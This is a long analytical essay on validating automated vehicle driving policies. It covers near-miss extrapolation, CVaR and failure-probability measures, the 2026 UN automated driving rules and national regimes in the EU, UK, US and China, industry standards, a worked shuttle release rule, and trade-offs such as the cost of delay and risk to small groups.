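After 100,000 miles the developer has about 100 near misses, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so all three rows are plausible. After a million miles the standard error is about 0.03, which narrows the range to between 0.1 and 0.8 crashes per million miles if σ is known. This range is still wide, but there is a 72% chance of no crashes over the same distance, and counting crashes would then give an estimate of zero.

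Extrapolations like these need checking against real crashes. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, tested the method at 12 intersections with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, and used the shortest gaps to estimate the rate of right-angle crashes. At seven of the 12 intersections, the estimate fell within the confidence interval from the crash records. The observation periods were short, and they calculated that three to six weeks of observation would match the precision of three years of crash counts. But the study covered human drivers at fixed places, and an automated car may crash in other ways.

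### Near misses before deployment and under a shift

Before deployment, the method is mainly useful for comparing releases and conditions. Suppose near misses in a new city are no more frequent but slightly deeper, so that σ rises from 0.25 to 0.30 seconds. If ξ is zero, crashes become almost four times as common. About 100 near misses would be enough to detect this change in σ. The car would have that many in 100,000 miles, long before it had enough crashes to detect the change from them alone. An analyst can also let σ depend on rain or traffic density if the test miles include enough of each condition.

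In supervised testing, a safety driver who takes over in a dangerous moment cuts the near miss short, so the most severe values are missing from the data. The developer has to simulate what would have happened next, which brings back the simulator's errors.

The fitted curve also can't account for crashes that happen without earlier near misses, such as those into Fail2Drive's painted walls. Illegally passing a school bus may not count as a near miss, because the time to collision stays long if no child steps out.

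## What current rules require before public roads

Vehicle law determines what a manufacturer must show before its cars are allowed on public roads and can produce crash and near-miss records there. It had no international rule for ADSs in general until 24 June 2026, when the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Neither prescribes a tail measure such as CVaR or sets a maximum crash rate. The manufacturer has to argue that its system is safe enough, and an authority or assessor judges the argument.

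### Legal force and starting dates

The two rules share most of their technical content but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. There, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the other parties recognise the approval. The GTR comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTRs as non-binding templates. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that can't do so gives the World Forum its reasons in writing.

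Regulation No. 185 takes effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) explains that, without those objections, the regulation counts as adopted after six months and takes effect that day. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date, isn't bound by it then. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) correctly gives January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives "roughly one month" after the vote. The GTR, established by the June vote, has no set start date and gains legal force only where a country writes it into its own law.

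Mutual recognition makes countries rely heavily on the one authority that grants an approval. Switzerland asked whether the rule's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The UK's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a site that tracks UN vehicle rules. If the evidence comes mainly from German roads, the granting authority has to notice that it may not hold in Japan, where cars drive on the left.

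### The safety management system and the safety case

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and check that the remedies work. The UN rules require it to cover the whole life of the automated driving system and to be examined by auditors. Draft guidance on the rules addresses the company's safety policy, organisation, training and internal communication.

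An audit of procedures doesn't show how well a policy drives, and it may not show how well the procedures work. In July 2026 a proposal on the guidance removed the expectation that the company develop and maintain its staff's competence through structured training. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the replacement text is about whether training plans exist and are kept up. Checking that a plan exists is far easier for an auditor than checking whether the engineers understand importance weights.

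The safety case deals more directly with the policy. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, a maker might claim that its car gives way to pedestrians on wet roads at night and offer 10,000 simulated runs and 100 track runs as evidence. The maker would then have to argue that those runs are enough and that the simulator's wet roads are realistic. The evidence can include tail scores or averages, but an assessor who sees only policy A's mean cost of 1.99 can't tell that it crashes in 1% of its runs.

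The drafters chose this approach deliberately. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single performance figure. The choice is reasonable because a robotaxi in a city and a truck on a motorway need different tests, and developers can tune a policy to any fixed list of scenarios. But under this approach, two assessors with the same evidence may reach different decisions.

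According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an ADS can't rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. This restriction helps assessors because the policy on the road is the one the maker tested, at least until the next software update.

### The competent and careful driver

The general standard requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This sounds stricter than a comparison with the average driver, as in Waymo's benchmark, but nobody has recorded how often such competent and careful drivers crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and ADS developers in the US, objected that the January draft neither defined this baseline nor explained how a maker could show that it had reached it.

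A July 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and lets makers choose their method. Makers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, including any relevant national differences. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, check it against a list of behaviours, or do both, and the proposal does not presume that any approach is better. If they use data on real drivers, they must select and interpret it appropriately.

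A maker's freedom to choose the metric can decide which system passes. Suppose the reference driver has a mean cost of 2.2 and a CVaR of 15 at the 5% level. Policy A has a mean of 1.99 and a CVaR of 20.8, so it beats this driver on average but not in the tail. Policy B, with a mean of 2.40 and a CVaR of 10, does the reverse. If A's maker compares means and B's maker compares CVaRs, both can report that their policy is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

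The January draft also contained a rule that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". Taken literally, this excludes any policy with a tiny chance of causing a crash, and no test can show that the chance is zero. The Alliance wanted regulators to require the absence of unreasonable risk instead, because sensors can be blocked and other road users can be unpredictable. A system could meet that standard, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

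An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* confirms a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared in one of the GTR's annexes. The threshold applies to braking and does not limit how often a car may crash.

### Simulation, track tests and road tests

Makers have to validate an automated driving system (ADS) in simulation, on a test track and in real traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls this "multi-pillar validation". The rules distinguish nominal situations, critical situations and failures, so a maker can't rely on uneventful driving alone. Tests of critical situations and failures are stress tests in the sense used here. They may include a car cutting in at close range or a sensor that stops working.

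The maker's scenarios also have to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions in the operational design domain, and regulators audit the analysis behind them. These conditions include many shifts that an average from ordinary traffic would miss. If the domain includes rain, darkness and city streets, a safety case based on dry motorways would be incomplete. But the rules don't require a before-and-after comparison like Fail2Drive's paired routes, or a test in a city the developers have never used. They also don't limit how much worse a policy may drive in rain than in the dry.

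The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, so it can exclude snow, but the car must then handle leaving the domain. A UK paper for the drafting group lists leaving the domain as one reason for a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", such as stopping on the hard shoulder. This fallback works for shifts the car can recognise, but not for hazards like Fail2Drive's painted walls, which can stand on a dry street in daylight, well inside the domain.

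Simulators must meet credibility criteria before their results count. The Alliance calls the draft's provisions on this extremely prescriptive and objects that some cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also complains that the draft has no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing could go on indefinitely. The missing benchmark matters more for rare failures because it leaves open how much testing is required. Qualified staff and good records make simulator errors less likely, but only track tests can show how many simulated passes are unsafe.

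Authorities can also run their own tests, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes such confirmatory testing in the compliance assessment. These tests can reveal a false claim or a serious weakness but can't confirm a low failure rate. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent tests in a row, and one that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance.

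### Monitoring after approval

Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer has to monitor them, send periodic reports and report serious events. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder. This monitoring is the only part of the UN rules that measures performance under the conditions the cars actually meet, but it starts after the public is already exposed to the risk.

The January draft distinguished "significant" from "critical" occurrences. Its thresholds included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires towing. The Alliance argues that the injury threshold could cover someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that the towing threshold could cover a car immobilised by a broken sensor after a light knock. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's Standing General Order, which already requires companies to report certain crashes.

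Narrow reporting thresholds exclude warning signs, although broad ones produce more paperwork. The school-bus violations in Atlanta and Austin involved no injury or damage, so neither threshold would have covered them. The guidance group spent part of its July meeting on reporting provisions for other operational problems, which would have to apply to violations like these.

### Guidance and unfinished work

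The guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules the same way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that the drafting body sent it to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 should already be in force by then.

A second phase of work begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029. In papers for this phase, the UK found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and the reverse. Also in these papers, Japan wants the group to consider whether end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions, need their own requirements. It is concerned that outsiders can't see how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard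 to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of a crash. The current rules are technology-neutral, so a learned policy faces the same requirements as hand-written software.

The second phase will also consider "leading" metrics, which measure danger before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested several on SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of people driving in the US, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation between crashes and normal driving and 1 means perfect separation, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results, but crashes are so rare that the metrics would still raise many false alarms. If the readings for crashes and for normal driving followed normal distributions of equal width, a distance threshold that flagged 5% of normal driving would catch only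 about half the crashes. The data also come from human drivers, so we can't use them to determine which signs precede a learned policy's crashes.

### The EU and the UK

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles and is more specific than the UN rules. Its annexes contain parameters for test scenarios, criteria for simulators and duties to report on vehicles in use. The EU has since added separate specifications for automated valet parking. The simulator criteria cover what the tool can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended use. These criteria are sensible, but a simulator could do well on each of them in ordinary driving and still miss rare failures.

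The EU rule also comes closest to a numerical limit on harm. Manufacturers must set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and the rule gives the example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This is a simple tail measure, a failure probability with death as the threshold. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them.

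At an average of 25 miles per hour, one death in ten million hours is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the US rate. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. That is almost three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A maker seeking its first approval therefore can't demonstrate the rate by driving and has to extrapolate from simulation and near misses.

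In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Act sets no numerical target for either aim. In June 2026 the government consulted on a draft, *Automated vehicles statement safety principles* (2026), which deals separately with careful and competent behaviours, safety outcomes and the overall improvement in road safety.

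The separation is useful because the aims can conflict. Overall road safety is an average across the whole country, so it can improve while one situation gets more dangerous. A fleet that prevented 100 injuries at junctions but caused 5 beside school buses would make the roads safer overall without driving carefully near the buses.

### China and the United States

China is preparing a mandatory national standard alongside the GTR. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reports that the standard has been drafted and is going through approval. The standard sets safety baselines for different levels of automation, includes provisions against users misusing or over-trusting the system, and introduces standardised test scenarios. China's representative told the UN drafting body that the standard builds on the GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

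Standard scenarios make results easier to compare, because every maker faces the same test and assessors have less discretion. But if makers know the official scenarios in advance, a pass is weaker evidence of how a system will drive on other roads, just as a high score on a familiar benchmark is weaker evidence of how a model will handle new cases.

According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule specific to ADSs was in force in the United States in May 2026. Makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and measurable. NHTSA has examined how 81 of these standards could apply to unusual vehicle designs. The standards deal with equipment such as electronic stability control, so compliance with them doesn't show that a driving policy makes safe decisions.

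The regulator mostly checks vehicles after certification, through investigations, recalls and requests for information. In September 2026 federal officials opened an audit query into Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. In a country with type approval, an authority would have to approve the car before its first sale.

US law also makes it hard to copy the GTR directly. Assessing a safety case requires judgement, and a manufacturer can't certify its own compliance with a standard that depends on an assessor's opinion. The Alliance therefore wants objective metrics for each scenario, though it accepts that research hasn't yet produced a measurable human benchmark. A limit on CVaR would meet that demand only if the standard also fixed the severity weights, the level α and the list of scenarios.

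NHTSA has chosen voluntary guidance for now. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on topics including safety cases, validation methods, work zones and monitoring after deployment. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter, so American manufacturers will probably not have complete federal guidance before late 2027.

California fills part of the gap with permits for testing and deployment. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that in the first phase of testing, a human test driver has to watch the surroundings, the vehicle's performance and the ADS. The state can also restrict a permit quickly, as it did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026. Such restrictions are a strong check on a fault that has already appeared in traffic, but someone has to notice the fault first.

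| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Tail measure | Tests beyond ordinary driving | Numerical limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Due in force about 30 January 2027 | None prescribed | Critical situations and failures | None |
| GTR No. 26 | Adopted, but needs national rules | None prescribed | Critical situations and failures | None |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Death rate, as an example | Scenarios with set parameters | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an example |
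| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Safety principles in draft | None in the Act | None in the Act | None in the Act |
| US federal standards | No rule specific to ADSs | None | None for driving decisions | None for driving decisions |

### Voluntary standards on unknown hazards and residual risk

Makers often build their safety cases on voluntary industry standards, which deal with unforeseen hazards more directly than most of these laws. One of these standards, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises the standard's subject as performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. For example, a camera has a performance limitation if it can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky even when it has no fault.

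ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers first reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, for instance by improving the camera or excluding low sun from the operational design domain. They then look for unknown hazardous scenarios through varied simulation, searches and road driving, so that they can reduce the risk in those too. Finally, the maker has to argue that the residual risk, including from scenarios still unknown, is acceptable.

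That last step requires a judgement about $h$, the share of real runs with untested hazards, and ISO 21448 doesn't give a value for it. A maker can report how often new kinds of hazard still appear as test miles accumulate. If 100,000 miles in a new city reveal no new kinds, that is some evidence that $h$ is small there, but it doesn't show how severe any untested hazards would be.

ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based testing on motorways. It groups hazards by whether they disturb perception, arise from other traffic or affect control of the vehicle, and it focuses on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a vehicle that cuts in, engineers could use traffic data to find the range of speeds and gaps that occur. They could then use a model of a competent and careful driver to identify which collisions within that range a person could avoid, and the ADS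 should therefore avoid too.

In practice this is a worst-case requirement, because one avoidable collision anywhere in the range counts against the system, however good its average. It also does not count crashes that no driver could prevent, which many adversarial searches produce. But the limits of the range come from recorded traffic, so the rarest events are the most likely to fall outside it. A driver model with normal human reactions may also classify some crashes as unavoidable even though a computer could prevent them.

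UL 4600, an American standard, covers the whole safety case. It lists hazards, possible gaps in the argument and kinds of evidence that the maker has to consider, and it calls for an independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold once the cars are in use. If a maker assumed one hard-braking event per 1,000 miles and the fleet records five, the maker has to revisit the safety case. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance and no minimum test mileage.

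*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, aren't sufficient for highly automated vehicles, and recommends UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to complement them. Together these standards make it harder to overlook a hazard. But a manufacturer that follows all of them still chooses its own risk measure and acceptable risk level, so it can comply fully without calculating how bad its worst runs are on average.

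## What a validation standard should require

Manufacturers can still choose their own risk measure and limit, so a useful standard would have to specify how to decide whether to release a policy. The main proposals are a numerical threshold, a safety case judged by auditors, a fixed set of scenario tests, and staged deployment with monitoring. A standard can combine these. For example, *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a safety case that includes overall and scenario-specific risk limits.

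### Numbers, auditors, scenarios or staged release

The best-known numerical threshold is a "positive risk balance", which requires automated cars to cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a 2017 report by a German ethics commission. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains how a company can derive more specific numbers under ISO 21448. The company picks a benchmark, such as accident statistics or a comparable system already in use, derives an acceptable rate for each kind of harm, and turns that rate into tests with a pass mark. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the main argument for doing this, which is that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative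 analysis.

Canada, China, the EU, the UK and the US all welcomed the UN drafts that rely on safety cases, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. An auditor reviewing a safety case can consider hazards that a general threshold would miss, such as standing passengers who fall when a shuttle brakes. But auditors need a shared idea of what counts as safe. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found that the EU's 2022 regulation defines "unreasonable" risk but neither "risk" nor "safety", and recommend explicit definitions.

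That regulation also contains the clearest fixed scenario tests. Under the European Union's rule, a car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

$$\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, β the maximum braking (6 m/s²), ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ the time until the brakes reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the threshold is 1.41 seconds. For a vehicle with standing passengers, the rule assumes much gentler braking, which raises the threshold to 3.05 seconds.

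Liu and colleagues combine their estimate of Autoware's crash rate with a fixed test of 14 driving skills. To justify testing such basic skills, they cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They run each case three times, and the system fails a skill if it collides even once.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenario types in both the May 2025 version of the study and the October 2026 version by Liu and colleagues, but not the same six. Cut-ins changed from a fail to a pass, for example, and unprotected left turns from a pass to a fail. The number of cases also changed, from 46 to 36 for cut-ins and from 53 to 91 for left turns. When one collision is enough to fail, a system that crashes in 1% of runs has a 70% chance of passing 36 cases but only a 40% chance of passing 91.

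Waymo is the most prominent company to use staged deployment. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company approves each deployment on the basis of stated metrics and then monitors whether the cars meet them. The best reason for this approach is that only real roads contain the hazards nobody thought to simulate. However, outsiders can't check the results unless the company publishes its mileage. Koopman and Widen also warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company withdraws it.

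### Scores, shifts and secret scenarios

A standard should require the mean, a failure probability and CVaR from the same runs, each with a confidence interval. The tail scores would reveal crashes that the mean can hide, as it does for policy A. Computing them takes almost no extra time, but narrow intervals require many more runs. Developers could manipulate the scores by choosing convenient severity weights or dismissing bad runs as simulator errors, so the regulator should fix the weights and α before testing, and the developer should list every excluded run. Few experiments have tested whether tail scores rank policies better under a shift, so the main reason to report them is that they reveal severe failures.

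The developer should also declare which shifts the results allow for and justify their size. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. A company moving from the safest type to the most dangerous might plan for dangerous situations to become five times as common, which corresponds to an α of 20%. This requirement would catch a safety case that covers only the conditions in which the car does well.

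Testing combinations of changes takes many runs. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, so 500,000 runs leave about 15,600 for each. If none of the runs for a combination fails, that shows only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 5,200. A company could save money and look better by declaring a narrow set of shifts. Fleet data can reveal this later, for instance if the cars encounter heavy rain ten times as often as the company assumed. The European Union's regulation also advises against limiting critical scenarios to values already recorded.

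Developers can tune a policy to any scenario they know, so regulators should publish the types of test scenario but keep the exact ones secret. A large gap between a policy's scores on public and secret scenarios would suggest tuning. Liu and colleagues make tuning harder by randomising the traffic on every lap. Whenever a policy fails a secret scenario, the developer needs to know why, so the regulator has to reveal the scenario and replace it. Developers might also work out the secret scenarios by submitting many versions and comparing the results, so regulators should limit the number of attempts.

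### Simulator errors, weak searches and timid cars

Evidence that a simulator is generally accurate doesn't show that it reproduces rare failures. A standard should therefore require some simulated passes to be repeated on a test track, although this takes days of work. The assessor should choose these passes at random, since a developer could pick the ones with the widest margins. The developer should also state which parts of the system the simulator bypassed. For example, Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so their crash rate doesn't include crashes caused by perception failures.

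An adversarial search that finds no crash is weak evidence of safety if it used few runs. Developers should report the number of runs, the method, its settings and the disturbances it could use. An ineffective method can miss crashes even with many runs, so an assessor could plant a known fault in a copy of the policy and see whether the search finds it. The search should also concentrate on avoidable crashes. Practitioners in the review by Song and colleagues thought highly of CCTest, which calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle, given its braking and acceleration.

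Cars that hardly move do better on all these tests, so a standard should also check ordinary driving. Autoware passed the cut-in test in 2026 but overreacted in 81% of cases. In simulated traffic, it also stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going, and it blocked the junction. Nolte and colleagues warn that overly cautious driving reduces mobility. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement.

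Such a check requires little extra work because the data come from runs the developer needs anyway. But if faster trips improve the score, developers have a reason to make cars drive aggressively, so the check should set a minimum and give no credit for exceeding it. It should also count unnecessary stops as well as trip times, since a car could make up the lost time by driving faster on empty roads.

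### Updates and new areas

A new release can invalidate earlier test results, as Waymo's August 2025 update did for school buses. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update or expansion can make predictions from past data less reliable. Revalidating each release would catch some new faults, but repeating every track test each time would be slow.

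A standard could require the full simulated test every time and limit track tests to behaviour that has changed. CoCoMagic, a method in the review by Song and colleagues, finds such changes by running two versions on the same scenarios and searching for those where their rule violations differ most. A company entering a new area would also need a new declaration of shifts and new secret scenarios.

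Even small updates should go through the simulated test, because companies could label a large change "minor" to avoid the work. The European Union's regulation already requires the car's event records to identify the software version, so analysts can compare releases. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring that gives an early warning when a system departs from the behaviour expected at approval.

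### A release rule for an imaginary shuttle

Suppose a town wants ten driverless shuttles, each making 30 five-mile trips a day. Each trip is one run. A smooth run costs 1, a run with an emergency stop that could throw a standing passenger costs 20, and a run with an injury crash costs 100, the maximum. Before a shuttle may carry passengers, even with an attendant, it must meet three conditions in simulation:

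- The probability of an injury crash is at most 1 in 50,000 runs, with 95% confidence. This is close to the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, which works out at one injury crash per 53,000 five-mile trips.
- CVaR at the 5% level is at most 15, with 95% confidence. Even if the worst runs became 20 times as common, the average run would then cost less than an emergency stop.
- At least 95% of trips finish within five minutes of the timetable.

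Completing 150,000 runs without an injury crash would satisfy the first condition, but a shuttle with an injury-crash rate one-fifth of the limit would do so only 55% of the time. The town therefore requires 500,000 runs and allows up to four injury crashes. That shuttle would pass this test 95% of the time, while one exactly at the limit would pass only 3% of the time. The analyst uses the same runs to calculate the CVaR limit, after changing the cost of the 0.17% of runs with the lowest cost to 100 to allow for sampling error.

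| Policy | Injury crashes | Runs with an emergency stop | Trips on time | Upper limit on injury-crash probability | Upper limit on CVaR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 4% | 98% | 1 in 79,000 | 19.6 | Fails on CVaR |
| F | 9 | 1% | 98% | 1 in 32,000 | 8.3 | Fails on crashes |
| G | 0 | 0% | 60% | 1 in 167,000 | 4.4 | Fails on punctuality |
| H | 1 | 1% | 98% | 1 in 105,000 | 8.2 | May start with an attendant |

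When the two safety measures disagree, the shuttle isn't released. In this test, CVaR mainly controls frequent, moderate harm, and the failure probability controls crashes. Policy E rarely injures anyone in a crash, but its passengers would experience about 12 emergency stops a day across the fleet, so the developer has to fix the braking and submit a new version. Policy F passes on CVaR because its nine crashes have little effect on an average over 25,000 runs. A shuttle without emergency stops could have more than 2,600 injury crashes in the test and still meet the CVaR limit. CVaR at a 1% level would respond more strongly to crashes, but no policy could then meet a limit of 15 with 500,000 runs, because the allowance for sampling error alone would add 17.

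A policy that truly exceeds either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the town doesn't need to correct for using two measures. It should correct for repeated attempts, because if a developer submitted 20 versions that were all exactly at the crash limit, there would be a 45% chance that at least one would pass the crash test.

The simulation is large but feasible. Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps in 936 hours on several cloud computers. If a shuttle run takes as long to simulate as one of their laps, 500,000 runs would take 15 years on the same machines, or 39 days on 143 times as many machines. Importance sampling could reduce the computing time but might miss some kinds of failure.

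Policy H still isn't ready to drive without an attendant. Even if 300 randomly chosen simulated passes all succeed when repeated on the track, the simulator could be missing failures in up to 1% of runs, which is 500 times the crash limit of 1 in 50,000. H's result also assumes the tested mix of traffic. If the situations in which H crashes are three times as common in the town as in the test, the upper bound on its crash probability rises to 1 in 35,000, which is over the limit. A town that expects such a shift should divide the allowed crash probability by three before testing.

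Ten shuttles would need 500 days to make 150,000 trips, so the town can't wait for road data to confirm the injury rate. It can check emergency stops much sooner. If the simulator is right, H should make about 90 emergency stops in the first month's 9,000 trips. If the attendants record 180, the simulator is wrong about braking, and the town should keep the attendants on board until the developer finds out why. A count near 90 would support the simulator on emergency stops but provide little evidence about injury crashes. Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty about injury crashes to accept before removing the attendants.

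### When the score becomes the target

Any published limit gives developers a reason to improve the number without improving the driving. Policy E's developer could make each emergency stop slightly gentler, just enough to count as an ordinary run. The upper limit on its CVaR would fall from 19.6 to 4.4, though passengers would barely notice the difference. A cost that rises smoothly with braking force would remove this loophole. Secret test scenarios and road monitoring would make others harder to exploit.

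Koopman argues for several separate limits, because a single weighted score lets good results in one area make up for bad ones in another. The conditions include a positive risk balance, defensive driving, obeying road rules and having no unresolved safety defects. Separate limits are harder to game than a single score, though a developer can still aim to pass each one by the smallest possible margin.

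### Setting limits before the science is ready

Nolte and colleagues point out that under type approval, legislators must write rules before a technology reaches the market. A badly chosen limit could keep good systems out or let bad ones in for years. There is also little evidence for choosing limits. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a study in which experts rate people's driving, and notes that it would have to be much larger to yield numerical criteria for Europe's different driving cultures.

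But if a rule omits numerical limits, the company or the assessor decides privately how much risk is acceptable. A sensible compromise is to set the reporting requirements now and give every numerical limit an expiry date. Regulators would then receive comparable results from different companies, which they could use to set better limits later.

### The cost of delay

If automated cars are already safer than human drivers, each month of testing that delays their release could lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes the best-known version of this argument, using a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulation delays the cars until 2040, when they are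 nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 possible futures, early introduction always saved more lives in the long term and usually did in the near term.

The conclusion depends on cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. It also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer, though Kalra acknowledges that no accepted method for this exists. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and states that this did not influence the report.

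The delay in the model is also much longer than the delay a validation standard would cause. Waiting 20 years leads to 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 per year of delay. By this crude average, a six-month test that held back the whole technology would lead to 13,000 more deaths, which is a serious objection to such a test. But a standard normally delays one company's release. Suppose the company's cars would drive 1% of US miles, on which human drivers would cause about 400 deaths a year. A six-month delay would mean 20 more deaths if the cars were 10% safer than human drivers, and 160 more if they were 80% safer. If the cars were 50% more dangerous, the delay would prevent 100 deaths.

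The objection is therefore strongest for a company like Waymo, whose cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A standard can account for this by letting an existing service keep operating on the basis of its road record while the company tests what has changed. A newcomer with no such record has a weaker case for skipping the tests.

Koopman and Widen object that early deployment puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones. Kalra also warns that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thinks the right time for release is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

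### Risk to a few people

Even a correct average can hide harm to a small group. Koopman imagines automated cars that cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran red lights. Few people would accept that result, despite the much lower average. Koopman and Widen cite a milder example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

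Real incidents can also cluster. San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, a poor district, according to Koopman (2024). This doesn't prove that the cars drove worse there, since the figures don't include how much the cars drove in each district.

CVaR doesn't solve this problem, because it sorts runs by cost regardless of who was hurt. Policy A's CVaR is the same whether its ten crashes injure a mix of people or only children. A standard would need separate results for groups such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and wheelchair users. A European Commission ethics report that Koopman and Widen cite goes further and recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk than before, even if total harm falls.

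A strict version of that rule would be hard to apply. If an assessor tested 20 groups separately at the 5% level, a system exactly as safe as human drivers for every group would still appear worse for at least one of them 64% of the time. Small groups also have too few crashes to compare. If human drivers injured a child once in 2.5 million shuttle trips, showing with 95% confidence that a system does no worse would take 7.5 million trips without such an injury.

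Koopman's version is more practical because it forbids only a "substantive" increase in risk to an identifiable group. Regulators can also directly measure how often cars behave dangerously, such as by passing stopped school buses or failing to give way at crossings. These events are common enough to count, and a company can correct the behaviour before a child is hurt.
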